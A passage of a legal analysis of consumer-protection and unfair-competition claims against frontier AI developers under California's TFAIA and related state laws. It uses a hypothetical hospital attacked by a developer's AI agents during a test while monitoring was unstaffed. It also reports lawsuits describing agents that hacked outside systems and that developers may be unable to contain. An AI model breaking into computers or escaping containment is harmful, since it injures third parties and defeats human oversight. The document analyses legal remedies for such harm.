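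*Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) is even more useful to the hospital. Customers claimed that the bank had raised fees without the disclosures required by the federal Truth in Savings Act. Congress had repealed customers' right to sue under that act, and the bank argued that they were trying to revive the abolished claim. The California Supreme Court disagreed, partly because Congress had left state disclosure laws in place. It also explained that a UCL plaintiff enforces the UCL rather than the borrowed statute, is limited to the UCL's own remedies, and uses the borrowed statute only to show what counts as unlawful.

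The hospital should be able to borrow from the TFAIA, which doesn't mention a private right to sue, if customers can borrow from a statute after the legislature deliberately took away their right to sue under it. Section 17205 of the UCL also helps the hospital, because it makes the UCL's remedies cumulative to those in other laws "unless otherwise expressly provided". The developer would therefore have to point to express words in the TFAIA that rule out UCL remedies. The closest is the word "only", which applies to suits for the civil penalty.

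### Where borrowing stops

The developer's best precedent is *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), which the same court decided on the same day as *Rose*. After a fire damaged Yanting Zhang's property, she claimed that her insurer had advertised prompt payment but never meant to pay the full value of the damage. The Insurance Code bans unfair claims handling, and the court had held in *Moradi-Shalal* that private people can't sue over that ban. In *Zhang* it said they can't borrow the ban through the UCL either. Zhang's suit survived only because false advertising and bad faith are unlawful regardless of the Insurance Code's rules on claims handling.

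The Insurance Code does not expressly forbid borrowing. The developer could therefore argue that a court may infer a bar from a statute's general design, and that the TFAIA has a similar design because a single public official enforces it.

The hospital would answer that insurance has an unusual history. The state's Insurance Commissioner can hold hearings, order an insurer to stop a practice and impose penalties, so the legislature had set up a working alternative to private suits. The court had also seen nine years of private litigation under *Royal Globe* before it changed its mind, and blamed that litigation for extra lawsuits and inflated settlements. The TFAIA has no commissioner or hearings, so if the attorney general decides not to sue over an empty monitoring desk, the act offers no other way to make the developer staff it. This distinction is reasonable, but a judge already worried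 about a flood of suits could find it unconvincing.

*Loeffler v. Target* (2014) sets another limit on UCL claims. Shoppers claimed that Target had charged them sales tax on exempt takeaway coffee. The California Supreme Court rejected their claim because state law sends tax disputes through a tax agency, and only the retailer can ask for a refund. A consumer suit would have bypassed that procedure by letting a court decide whether the coffee was taxable. A suit claiming that a developer broke its framework wouldn't bypass a comparable procedure, since no California agency decides whether a developer has kept its promises.

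### The privacy policy law as a model

California has previously required companies to publish a document and follow it. Its Online Privacy Protection Act, in force since 2004, requires commercial websites that collect personal information about Californians to post a privacy policy. Under section 22576 of the Business and Professions Code, a company violates the act if it fails to follow its posted policy either knowingly and willfully or negligently and materially.

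Under the privacy act, as under the TFAIA, the company largely decides what to promise, and the statute makes the promise binding but doesn't itself give private people a right to sue. The privacy act has no penalty of its own and is enforced through the UCL. California's attorney general used the UCL in 2012 to sue Delta Air Lines over a phone app with no privacy policy. Delta won, but only because a federal law on airlines preempted the claim.

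Private plaintiffs have borrowed the act as well. In *Svenson v. Google* (2015), a woman who had bought an app claimed that Google had broken its privacy policy by passing her details to the app's developer. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss her UCL claim, which rested partly on section 22576. The hospital wants to use a framework in a similar way, although one trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss doesn't bind other courts.

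The hospital's position is weaker than Svenson's on enforcement, because the TFAIA names an exclusive enforcer for its penalty and the privacy act doesn't. It is stronger on fault, because a plaintiff who relies on the privacy act has to show willfulness or a material, negligent breach, while the TFAIA's duty to comply with a framework has no fault requirement.

The privacy cases also suggest that the hospital should expect most of the dispute to be over whether it lost money or property. Plaintiffs in those cases have often failed because they couldn't show that they had. In *In re Facebook Privacy Litigation* (2011), for example, a federal judge dismissed a UCL claim because Facebook's users had paid nothing for the service, and losing personal information didn't count as losing money or property.

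### The "unfair" test and conduct that another law permits

A plaintiff who can't show that a developer broke a law can argue instead that the developer's practice is unfair. Suppose the developer promised only weekday monitoring and provided it. The developer has followed its framework, so the hospital has no violation to borrow, but the hospital could still argue that leaving dangerous agents unmonitored every weekend is unfair.

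California's courts don't agree on what "unfair" means. For suits between competitors, the California Supreme Court limited the word in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) to conduct that violates the letter or spirit of the antitrust laws or otherwise threatens competition. It left consumer cases open, and the appeal courts have since used three tests:

- **Balancing:** the harm to victims outweighs the usefulness of the practice.
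- **Tethering:** the practice goes against a public policy found in a specific constitutional provision, statute or regulation.
- **Federal-style:** the practice causes substantial injury that its benefits don't outweigh and that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided.

The hospital is neither a competitor nor a customer of the developer, so it's uncertain which test a judge would choose. The hospital would do reasonably well under the balancing test if weekend staff cost little compared with the attacks they could stop. It could also argue that no hospital can protect itself by choosing a more careful AI developer. The tethering test is less promising because, although the TFAIA declares a policy of managing catastrophic risk, a developer that followed a properly drafted framework would say it had honored that policy.

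*Cel-Tech* also created a defense, usually called the safe harbor. Independent phone dealers had sued a cellular company for selling phones below cost to win subscribers. The court said a plaintiff can't use the UCL against conduct the legislature has allowed. But for the defense to succeed, another law must "bar" the action or "clearly permit the conduct", and a legislature doesn't permit something just by failing to ban it.

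The developer with the weekday desk would claim this safe harbor, arguing that the legislature let companies choose their own safeguards. That argument fails under the court's distinction, because the TFAIA requires developers to describe and follow their safeguards but does not declare those safeguards sufficient. The developer would have a better argument about incident reports, because the TFAIA treats a company that follows an approved federal standard as complying with the state's rules. A plaintiff would struggle to show that filing a report on a schedule the state had approved was unfair.

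### Who has lost money or property

Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL suit on behalf of the general public, even without being harmed. Some lawyers abused this, including the Trevor Law Group, which sued large numbers of auto repair shops and restaurants over minor regulatory violations and then offered to settle. In November 2004, California's voters approved Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have "lost money or property as a result of" the practice they challenge. Stop Youth Addiction could not have brought its suit under this rule, though the court's reasoning about borrowing still stands.

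The California Supreme Court explained the requirement in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), a suit by people who had bought locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. They had standing because they wouldn't have bought the locks if the labels had been accurate. The court added that there are many ways to lose money or property, including paying for something that would otherwise have been unnecessary. A hospital that spends $6 million on new servers after an attack has clearly lost money in that way.

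The court in *Kwikset* also held that a plaintiff must have an economic loss to sue, but that it needn't be a loss the defendant has to repay. The hospital probably can't get restitution, so the developer would likely argue that it has no standing, as some lower courts had thought before *Kwikset*.

The injured patient would have standing only for financial losses, such as the cost of extra treatment, because pain isn't money or property. The shareholders would struggle even though a fall from $100 to $88 is an economic loss, because a California appeal court held in *Bowen v. Ziasun Technologies* (2004) that the UCL doesn't cover securities transactions. Some later courts have read that decision narrowly, but investors would still do better under securities law.

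Organizations can sometimes sue over money they spend responding to a problem. The California Medical Association objected to an Aetna policy of discouraging referrals to providers outside the insurer's network, and its staff spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising doctors about it. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that this diversion of staff time could be a loss of money or property if the policy threatened a genuine mission the organization was already pursuing and the spending was separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

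An association of California hospitals could use this rule in the example case. Suppose it already advised its members on computer security, and after the attack it paid consultants $50,000 to work out how hospitals could detect the developer's agents. It would have a good argument for standing. The argument would be much weaker if the association had hired the consultants to help prepare its complaint, or if it would have bought the same advice anyway.

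### What the hospital could win

Restitution is the only money private plaintiffs can recover under the UCL. The California Supreme Court set this limit in *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003). Korea Supply expected a commission of more than $30 million if the Canadian manufacturer it represented won a South Korean military contract. It claimed that a rival, later part of Lockheed, had won the contract through bribes and sexual favors. The court assumed the allegations were true but refused to order Lockheed to hand over its profits under the UCL, because Korea Supply had never owned that money. Restitution only returns what the defendant took from the plaintiff or what already belonged to the plaintiff.

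The hospital has the same problem. It paid the $6 million to the sellers of its new servers, and the $34 million is lost income from operations it had to cancel. The developer received neither amount. The result would be different if the agents had taken $500,000 from the hospital's bank account and used it to rent computers for the developer's test, because the developer would then have benefited from the hospital's own money.

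Section 17206 reserves the UCL's civil penalties, of up to $2,500 per violation, for suits by the attorney general and certain local prosecutors.

So the hospital would ask for an injunction. Under section 17203, a judge can make any order necessary to prevent an unlawful practice, and could require the developer to staff the desk every weekend and report its staffing to the court. The hospital would have to show that the problem is likely to recur. If the developer hired a weekend team the day after the attack, it would argue that there was nothing left to prevent. Judges tend to be skeptical of reforms that begin only once a lawsuit has started, but a permanent team with a year of complete staffing records would probably persuade them.

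The developer could also change its framework. The unlawful practice is failing to comply with the published promise, so a developer that replaced "round-the-clock" monitoring with "weekday" monitoring would be complying again, and an order to follow the framework would no longer help the hospital. This is the most serious weakness in UCL claims based on the TFAIA. The hospital could ask for an order requiring weekend monitoring regardless of the framework, but it would then have to rely on the less certain "unfair" test.

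Under the TFAIA's rule on material changes, a company that weakened its framework after letting its agents disable a hospital would have to explain publicly why it planned to watch them less. It might choose to pay for the weekend staff instead.

The hospital may recover some or all of its attorney's fees. The UCL has no provision on fees, but section 1021.5 of California's Code of Civil Procedure lets a court award them to a plaintiff whose suit enforces an important right and benefits the public. The hospital would be wise to sue in state court, because a federal appeals court held in *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020) that a plaintiff in federal court can't get restitution under the UCL if damages would be an adequate remedy. Some federal trial judges have applied the same reasoning to injunctions. The developer could easily make that argument by pointing to the hospital's negligence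 claim, which seeks damages.

### When judges decline to step in

Even if the hospital proves its case, the judge can decline to issue an injunction. California courts sometimes abstain from UCL cases that would require them to take over an agency's job or settle a complex question of economic policy.

In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), another understaffing case, nursing home residents sued under the UCL, alleging that a group of homes had failed to provide the 3.2 hours of nursing per patient per day that state law required. The appeal court upheld the trial judge's decision to abstain. A judge would have had to classify the homes, work out which employees' hours counted, and then supervise staffing across many facilities, which was work for the state health department.

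The developer would cite *Alvarado*, but this case is much simpler because the court would only have to check one staffing schedule against one sentence in the framework. Also, no agency is responsible for inspecting developers' monitoring desks. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports, but it doesn't license models or approve frameworks.

In *Arce v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2010), another appeal court reversed a decision to abstain. A father claimed that Kaiser had a policy of denying certain autism therapies, and the court thought a judge could decide whether the policy was unlawful without reassessing each patient's treatment. Deciding whether a company kept a specific promise is also an ordinary task for a judge. But if the company had promised "appropriate oversight", the judge would have to decide how a frontier laboratory ought to run its tests.

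### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

In the most ambitious UCL suit so far, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026 to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from building more capable AI. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026.

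Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with July's attack on Hugging Face, then describes other incidents that it attributes to AI agents. They include an attempt to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

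Much of the complaint's opening consists of the defendants' own warnings. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could permanently destroy humanity. Such statements make it hard for a company to call the danger unforeseeable, but they don't show that any particular practice is illegal.

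The complaint also cites a share-offering document, which Anthropic amended on 10 November, where the company allegedly said that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. This is useful evidence for plaintiffs who want an injunction. Courts prefer to let people sue for damages after the event, but that would do little for the people harmed if neither the company nor its insurers could pay.

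#### The orders the nonprofits want

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two requests. One is for an order barring each defendant from developing or deploying systems more capable than its most capable system on the day of filing. The other is to bar the defendants from letting AI systems autonomously carry out or direct research into more capable ones.

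The first order would be difficult to write because an injunction must state clearly what the defendant may not do. A new model might be better than its predecessor at programming but worse at chemistry, and the judge would need a way to decide whether it was "more capable". The second order would be somewhat easier to define, but the judge would still have to specify how much human direction makes research no longer autonomous.

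#### How the nonprofits claim to have lost money

The four groups claim to have moved resources away from planned work to deal with the harms threatened by each company's models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026), an Associated Press report. None of them says that an AI agent hacked it. Their diverted-resources argument closely follows the medical association's argument against Aetna.

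The defendants will probably examine each group's mission. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on AI risk, so the defendants can say that it was doing its usual job and diverted nothing. Public Citizen, a consumer group with many other causes, and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, can more easily point to work they put off. But they will have to show that the new spending served their existing missions, link it to each of the five companies, and separate it from the cost of the suit. The case can continue if even one of the four plaintiffs qualifies.

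The defendants may also ask California's courts to tighten the rule. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that groups opposed to an abortion drug could not gain standing by spending money to research the drug and campaign against it. That decision was about standing in federal courts, and state courts can be more generous. However, Proposition 64 declared that private UCL plaintiffs should have an injury of the kind the US Constitution requires, so the defendants have a plausible reason to cite the decision. A trial judge in San Francisco will have to follow *Aetna* unless the state's Supreme Court changes it.

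#### Nuisance or a broken framework

The complaint's title and opening cite only the UCL, so the plaintiffs must take the standard for an unlawful practice from another law, which appears to be public nuisance. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an accusation that the companies' business practices create a public nuisance. The Associated Press reports allegations that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property. These allegations closely match the definition of nuisance in section 3479 of California's Civil Code.

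Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post about the complaint, lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves in repeated cycles
- trying to build artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would surpass them
- putting advanced models into use despite a risk of catastrophe
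- running systems that break into outsiders' computers
- running systems that their developers may be unable to contain

The list doesn't include breaking a framework, and none of these accounts mentions the TFAIA. The suit therefore seems to rest on nuisance law, though accounts this brief could leave out a secondary claim.

If so, the choice makes sense given what the plaintiffs want. An unfair competition claim based on a breach of the TFAIA would at most get them an order that a company follow its framework, and all five companies could comply while training a more capable model. The plaintiffs would also have to find a broken promise at each company, which is hard for outsiders who can't see staffing records or test logs. A nuisance claim can start from incidents that are already public. It also avoids the dispute over whether only the attorney general can enforce the TFAIA, and it wouldn't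 fail just because Congress displaced the act.

But nuisance is far less definite than a published promise. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by a considerable number of people, and judges decide what is unreasonable by weighing the harm against the social value of the activity. For frontier AI, a judge would have to weigh cyberattacks and a possible catastrophe against medical research, economic growth and the other benefits more capable models might bring. A judge would not need to do this to enforce a promise about weekend staffing.

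California's courts have upheld large nuisance claims against manufacturers. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay into a fund to remove the paint. The nonprofits can cite the case to show that a company may be liable for a hazard that spreads far beyond its premises. But the plaintiffs in that case were public authorities, the hazard was already in people's houses, and the court ordered a cleanup rather than an end to an industry's research.

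Private plaintiffs face an additional rule. Under section 3493 of the Civil Code, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person. The nonprofits could argue that they are suing under the UCL and need to satisfy only its standing rule, much as the customers in *Rose* didn't need a right to sue under the savings act. The defendants would reply that section 3493 is part of what makes a nuisance claim available in the first place. (The attorney general's suit against OpenAI relies on the same two laws, but a public enforcer needs neither a special injury nor lost money.)

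The companies could still raise the TFAIA as a defense. Under section 3482 of the Civil Code, an activity carried out "under the express authority of a statute" isn't a nuisance. The companies could argue that California considered the risks of frontier AI in 2025 and decided to regulate its development, not stop it. They could make the same argument under the *Cel-Tech* safe harbor. The TFAIA doesn't expressly authorize anyone to train a model, though, so the argument shouldn't succeed as a complete defense. It would be stronger against an injunction, because a court-ordered freeze would go much further than anything the legislature enacted.

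For the same reason, the nonprofits' suit is a much better candidate for abstention than the hospital's. The judge would have to decide how fast an entire industry may develop, which is a highly complex question of economic policy. Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Some of these companies are also defendants in the nonprofits' suit, which accuses them of moving too fast. The nonprofits could answer that no agency is doing the job the judge would take over. EconoTimes points out, for instance, that the White House accord OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September has no mandatory timeline or sanction.

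The narrower parts of the complaint are more likely to succeed. A judge who wouldn't stop five companies from developing superintelligence might still order one of them to keep its agents off the internet during tests, especially after repeated break-ins. That order would resemble the one the hospital wants, and the judge could check compliance without deciding what AI is worth to society.

#### The defendants' response so far

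As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling in the case and no court response from any defendant. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), published five days later, reports no ruling either. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after being served, so even a company served on the day of filing would have until mid-December. Meta declined to comment, according to Claims Journal, and the other companies didn't immediately respond to reporters.

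In a separate suit, Florida's attorney general asked a judge in September for a related order, which would bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reported that the motion was still pending in mid-November. A ruling wouldn't bind a court in San Francisco, but it could show how willing judges are to supervise AI development.

If the nuisance theory fails, the nonprofits could try to amend their complaint to allege a breach of the TFAIA. California lets a plaintiff amend once without permission early in a case, and judges often allow later amendments. The nonprofits would need to identify a specific promise that one of the companies had broken and show that they had spent money because of it.

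## False advertising and consumer deception claims

The hospital and the nonprofits are outsiders suing over a developer's conduct, but a paying customer can also sue over its statements. Consumer protection statutes in California, New York and Illinois ban misleading statements to buyers even if the company has broken no other law, so the customer can avoid most of the arguments about borrowing and exclusive enforcement. But she has to show that the statement was misleading and that she lost money because of it.

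Suppose a subscriber in California pays the developer in the example case $200 a month for personal use of its best model. She read the promise of round-the-clock monitoring before signing up, and says she would otherwise have chosen a rival. After paying for six months, she learns from the news about the attack and the empty monitoring desk. Her claim is stronger than the hospital's would be, because the hospital never read the promise and its $40 million loss came from the attack, not from a misleading statement.

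### California's three statutes

The first statute is the False Advertising Law (FAL), section 17500 of the Business and Professions Code. As the California Supreme Court explained in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2002), a company violates it if four things are true:

1. The company makes a statement to the public in California.
2. It does so intending, directly or indirectly, to sell goods or services.
3. The statement is about those goods or services and is untrue or misleading.
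4. The company knows this, or would know it if it took reasonable care.

The UCL's "fraudulent" test is easier to meet because a plaintiff must show that the company's conduct is likely to deceive members of the public, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. The UCL Practitioner's *Supreme Court preserves UCL class actions in In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009) stresses this difference from ordinary fraud, which requires a knowing lie. Any violation of the FAL also violates the UCL.

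The Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA) bans a list of specific practices, such as claiming that a service has qualities it lacks. It protects only individuals who buy for personal, family or household use. They can seek damages, sometimes including punitive damages, whereas private plaintiffs under the other two statutes can get only restitution and an injunction. Before suing for damages, the subscriber must notify the company and give it 30 days to correct the problem.

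The TFAIA's good-faith exception doesn't apply to any of these claims. A developer that had reasonable grounds to believe its statement could still defend itself under the FAL. It could also avoid CLRA damages by proving that it made an honest mistake despite reasonable precautions and then corrected it. This developer never scheduled anyone for weekends, so it would struggle to prove either defense.

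### Whether a framework is advertising

A framework doesn't look like an advertisement, and a large developer must publish one whether or not it helps sales. The developer would argue that the framework is a regulatory filing on a matter of public debate and that the First Amendment fully protects it.

Nike made a similar argument in *Kasky*. In 1996 and 1997, news reports accused the company's suppliers in China, Vietnam and Indonesia of underpaying and abusing factory workers. Nike answered in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said the factories followed local labor laws and paid, on average, double the local minimum wage. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued under the UCL and FAL, claiming that these statements were false.

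By four votes to three, the California Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. The majority treated Nike's statements as commercial speech, which gets no constitutional protection if it is false or misleading, and considered three things:

- **The speaker:** someone engaged in commerce.
- **The audience:** actual or potential customers, or people such as reporters who are likely to influence them.
- **The content:** factual claims about the speaker's own products or operations, made to promote sales.

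The statement does not have to be an advertisement, and claims about how a company makes its products count. *Nike v. Kasky Definition Commercial Speech* recounts that the US Supreme Court agreed to review *Kasky* but dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding it. *Kasky* therefore remains the law in California.

A developer sells AI services, and a statement about who monitors its agents is a factual claim about its operations. Officials and researchers read frameworks, but so do business customers and technology reporters. It is harder to establish that the developer made the claim to promote sales, because the TFAIA requires it to publish a framework, whereas Nike chose to answer its critics.

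But the TFAIA doesn't require the developer to promise weekend monitoring. The developer chose to make that promise, perhaps partly to reassure customers. A document can also help sell a product even if the law requires its publication. Food companies have to list their ingredients, for example, and shoppers use those lists to choose products.

Even so, a judge could find that a framework posted on a compliance page, and never mentioned to buyers, was not meant to sell anything. The subscriber would have a much stronger claim if the developer had repeated the promise on its pricing page, in a sales presentation or in an interview about why customers should trust its models. Her lawyers should look for such statements first and use the framework to show what the developer meant by them.

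*Kasky* also limits what a plaintiff can challenge. If the developer's chief executive writes that advanced AI needs careful oversight, that is an opinion in a public debate, which the plaintiff can't challenge. But if the same essay says that the company's staff watch its agents every weekend, the plaintiff can challenge that as a factual claim about the business.

### Promises and puffery

Companies can boast in general terms without legally misleading anyone. In *Consumer Advocates v. Echostar* (2003), a California appeal court treated a satellite television company's advertisement of "crystal clear" video as puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. But the company had also promised 50 channels and a seven-day program guide, and the court held that those were factual claims customers could challenge.

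A promise of human monitoring at all hours is closer to the claim of 50 channels, because anyone with the staffing records can check it, while "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is closer to the claim of a crystal clear picture. The Florida Attorney General (2026) relies partly on similarly general language in a complaint against OpenAI filed on 1 June, which cites the company's statement that safety is "core to our mission" as part of a deceptive marketing campaign. A private plaintiff in California would have a stronger case using the more specific messages the complaint also cites, such as assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers.

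A deception claim also depends on whether the statement is about the present or the future. "Our staff monitor agents around the clock" describes the present, so it is false if no one monitors them on weekends. "We will monitor agents around the clock" is a promise, and breaking it doesn't prove that it was misleading when the company made it, because plans sometimes change for honest reasons.

The subscriber has two answers if the developer used the future tense. First, California law treats a promise as a misrepresentation if the speaker never intended to keep it, and a company that never scheduled a weekend shift will have trouble proving that it meant to. Second, the framework stayed online, and a customer who reads "we will monitor" months after the framework took effect will reasonably assume that monitoring has begun.

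### Silence and the supply-chain suits

The claims discussed so far assume that the developer said something false. A customer might instead complain that the developer failed to disclose something, for example by leaving weekends out of its framework. California consumers have brought similar suits against food companies and mostly lost.

The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010 resembles the TFAIA. It requires large retailers and manufacturers to disclose what they do, if anything, to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their supply chains. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, although the act preserves remedies under other laws.

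In *Barber v. Nestlé* (2015), buyers of Fancy Feast cat food sued because some of its fish probably came from Thai boats that used forced labor. They argued that Nestlé should have said so on the package. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit, reasoning that the legislature had already decided what companies must disclose about forced labor and that this gave Nestlé a safe harbor under the UCL.

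The buyers also claimed that Nestlé's published standards for suppliers had misled them into thinking that the suppliers met those standards. The judge disagreed, because a reasonable person reading the documents in context would understand that suppliers might fall short. A developer could make the same argument about a framework full of phrases such as "we aim to" and "where practicable". The argument would be less convincing about weekend shifts, since a company has far more control over its own staffing than over a fishing boat in another country.

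Robert Hodsdon's suit against Mars over its chocolate failed for a different reason. Mars bought cocoa from Ivory Coast, where child and slave labor were well documented. Its website described its efforts to deal with the problem, but its wrappers did not. According to Midpage's *Robert Hodsdon v. Mars, Inc* (2018), Hodsdon didn't claim that Mars had said anything false. In *Hodsdon v. Mars, Inc* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, upheld the dismissal because the state's consumer laws did not require Mars to put the information on its labels.

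Under *Hodsdon*, a seller generally has to volunteer a fact only if it affects the product's central function. Class Law Group's *9th Circuit* lists two other conditions, that the fact be material to buyers and that there be a further reason to require disclosure, such as active concealment. The Ninth Circuit (2018) applied *Hodsdon* to shrimp sold by Costco, holding that slave labor in the supply chain was unrelated to the shrimp's function as food.

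The subscriber would probably lose a claim based only on the developer's failure to disclose, because her chatbot answers questions just as well whether or not someone is watching an internal test on Saturday. The developer could also cite *Barber* and argue that the TFAIA's list of ten subjects settles how much it must disclose. That argument has less support because the Ninth Circuit did not address the safe harbor in *Hodsdon*, as Faegre Drinker's *No Duty to Disclose Labor Issues on Product Labels* notes.

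None of this protects a developer that made a false statement. No part of the TFAIA permits false statements, and the Ninth Circuit limited *Hodsdon* to cases without "any affirmative misrepresentations". In a companion appeal about Nestlé chocolate, the court quoted California's rule that an omission can be actionable if it is "contrary to a representation actually made by the defendant". If a developer promises round-the-clock monitoring but doesn't disclose that nobody monitors on weekends, the omission is contrary to its promise.

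The cases therefore give developers a reason to say less. A developer that makes a detailed promise and breaks it risks being sued, while one that never mentions the subject is in roughly the same position as Mars, which the Ninth Circuit held had no duty to disclose on its labels the child and slave labor in its supply chain.

### Who read the promise

The biggest weakness in most consumer suits over a framework is that few customers will have read it. Since Proposition 64, a private plaintiff under the UCL or FAL must have lost money as a result of the violation. The California Supreme Court held in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009) that a plaintiff alleging deception must therefore show that she actually relied on the misleading statement.

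The court made reliance easier to prove. The statement needn't be the only or even the main reason for the purchase, as long as it played a substantial part. A court can infer reliance if the statement was material, meaning that a reasonable person would have considered it important when deciding what to buy. Smokers who had seen decades of tobacco advertising also didn't have to identify which advertisements had influenced them.

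The exception for long campaigns won't help most subscribers, because one document on a company's website is not comparable to decades of cigarette advertising. The subscriber in the example says she read the promise, and she would want evidence of this, such as her browsing history or a message to a friend comparing two developers' safety policies.

Under *Tobacco II*, a plaintiff who proves her own reliance can represent other buyers without proving that each of them relied on the promise. Later courts have still asked whether the other buyers were likely to have seen the statement. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the Ninth Circuit threw out a nationwide class of car buyers who complained about advertisements for a braking system, partly because the advertising was too limited to presume that they had all seen it. A developer would argue that its subscribers can't be presumed to have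 seen a document several clicks away from its subscription page.

### The suit over Anthropic's usage limits

A November 2026 ruling shows that a consumer case is much easier when the statement appears where people buy the product. In *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC*, in the Northern District of California, Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith sued Anthropic over its Claude Max plans, which the company sold as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than its Pro plan. According to the ruling, Pro costs $17 to $20 a month and the two Max plans cost $100 and $200.

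The multiples were accurate for each five-hour session, but Anthropic also set weekly limits that didn't rise in proportion. The plaintiffs calculated that, for one Claude model, the $100 plan gave 3.5 times Pro's weekly usage and the $200 plan gave six times.

Anthropic argued that it had never promised fixed usage rates (Law360, *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*) and pointed to a help page explaining that the multiples of five and 20 times the usage applied per session. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse answered on 6 November that customers paid by the month and could reasonably expect the multiples to apply per month. He also observed that the explanation was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*).

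Smith's CLRA claim survived, along with both plaintiffs' claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation. Tse dismissed the UCL and FAL claims and Kahn's CLRA claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Kahn hadn't given enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. Many people who pay $200 a month for an AI model use it for work, so the CLRA's personal-use requirement could exclude a large share of these subscribers.

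The ruling helps the subscriber in one respect, because Tse rejected Anthropic's argument that a Claude subscription was neither a "good" nor a "service" under the CLRA. Otherwise, the subscriber's case is harder than Smith's. Everyone who visited the sales page could see the usage claim, but the monitoring promise is in a separate document that most buyers never open. If an explanation two links away is too remote to correct a false impression, a promise that far away is probably too remote to have persuaded most customers.

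The subscriber may also lack a contract claim, since a subscription agreement doesn't necessarily include the framework. And she would find it harder than a Max customer to put a price on her loss. A Max customer who paid $200 a month and got six times Pro's weekly usage could say, very roughly, that he had overpaid by $80, because six Pro plans at $20 each would cost $120. She has no similar comparison to use, because nobody sells the same subscription with and without weekend monitoring.

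### New York's consumer statutes

Section 349 of New York's General Business Law bans deceptive acts in business, and section 350 bans false advertising. Gibson Dunn's *New York Court of Appeals Clarifies Reach of New York Consumer Protection* lists the three elements of a private claim under section 349: conduct directed at consumers, a materially misleading act, and a resulting injury.

New York doesn't require the strict reliance that California does, but a plaintiff must still connect the deception to her loss, usually by showing that she saw the statement. Business customers can also sue more easily than under the CLRA. In *Himmelstein v. Matthew Bender* (2021), which Gibson Dunn discusses, a law firm and others sued over an incomplete legal reference book. The state's highest court accepted that selling books to lawyers could be consumer-oriented, but the plaintiffs lost because the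 publisher had disclaimed any warranty that the book was accurate.

The RAISE Act disclaims private suits, so it matters how a New York subscriber describes her complaint. In *Schlessinger v Valspar Corp* (2013), the New York Court of Appeals considered five-year protection plans for furniture. One clause let the provider, Valspar, refund the price of a plan instead of honoring it if the store had closed. The store went bankrupt, and Valspar gave one customer, Brenda Pianko, her $100 back.

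She and another buyer argued that the clause broke a state law that private people can't enforce, which bars companies from terminating maintenance agreements early. They said Valspar had deceived them by including the clause, because doing so implied that it was legal. Section 349 covers only deception, and the court found their argument "too attenuated to be plausible" because it would mean that every company that broke a law without admitting it was deceiving its customers.

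A New York subscriber should therefore sue over the false statement itself, not over a breach of the RAISE Act, the same conclusion that followed from *Broder*, the cable-pricing case. The court in *Schlessinger* distinguished earlier gift-card cases, in which sellers had printed restrictions in type smaller than the law allowed, because tiny print can deceive people regardless of any statute.

Developers could also cite *Kerusa v. W10Z/515 Real Estate* (2009), on which *Schlessinger* relied. In *Kerusa*, an apartment buyer sued for fraud over defects left out of a document that New York's securities law required the seller to file. The court rejected the claim because the seller had no duty to disclose the defects apart from that law. A developer could argue that its framework, too, exists only because a statute requires it. But the apartment buyer sued over missing information, not a false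 statement. Two years later, in *Assured Guaranty v. J.P. Morgan*, the same court held that the securities law doesn't block claims that would stand without it. A claim that a false statement persuaded someone to subscribe would stand without the AI statute.

### The Illinois Consumer Fraud Act

The Illinois statute requires a deceptive act in the course of trade, an intent that consumers rely on it, and actual damage caused by the deception. It doesn't require an intent to deceive. As in New York, a claim based on a false statement doesn't depend on the state's frontier AI law, so a subscriber can sue before the framework duty starts in 2028.

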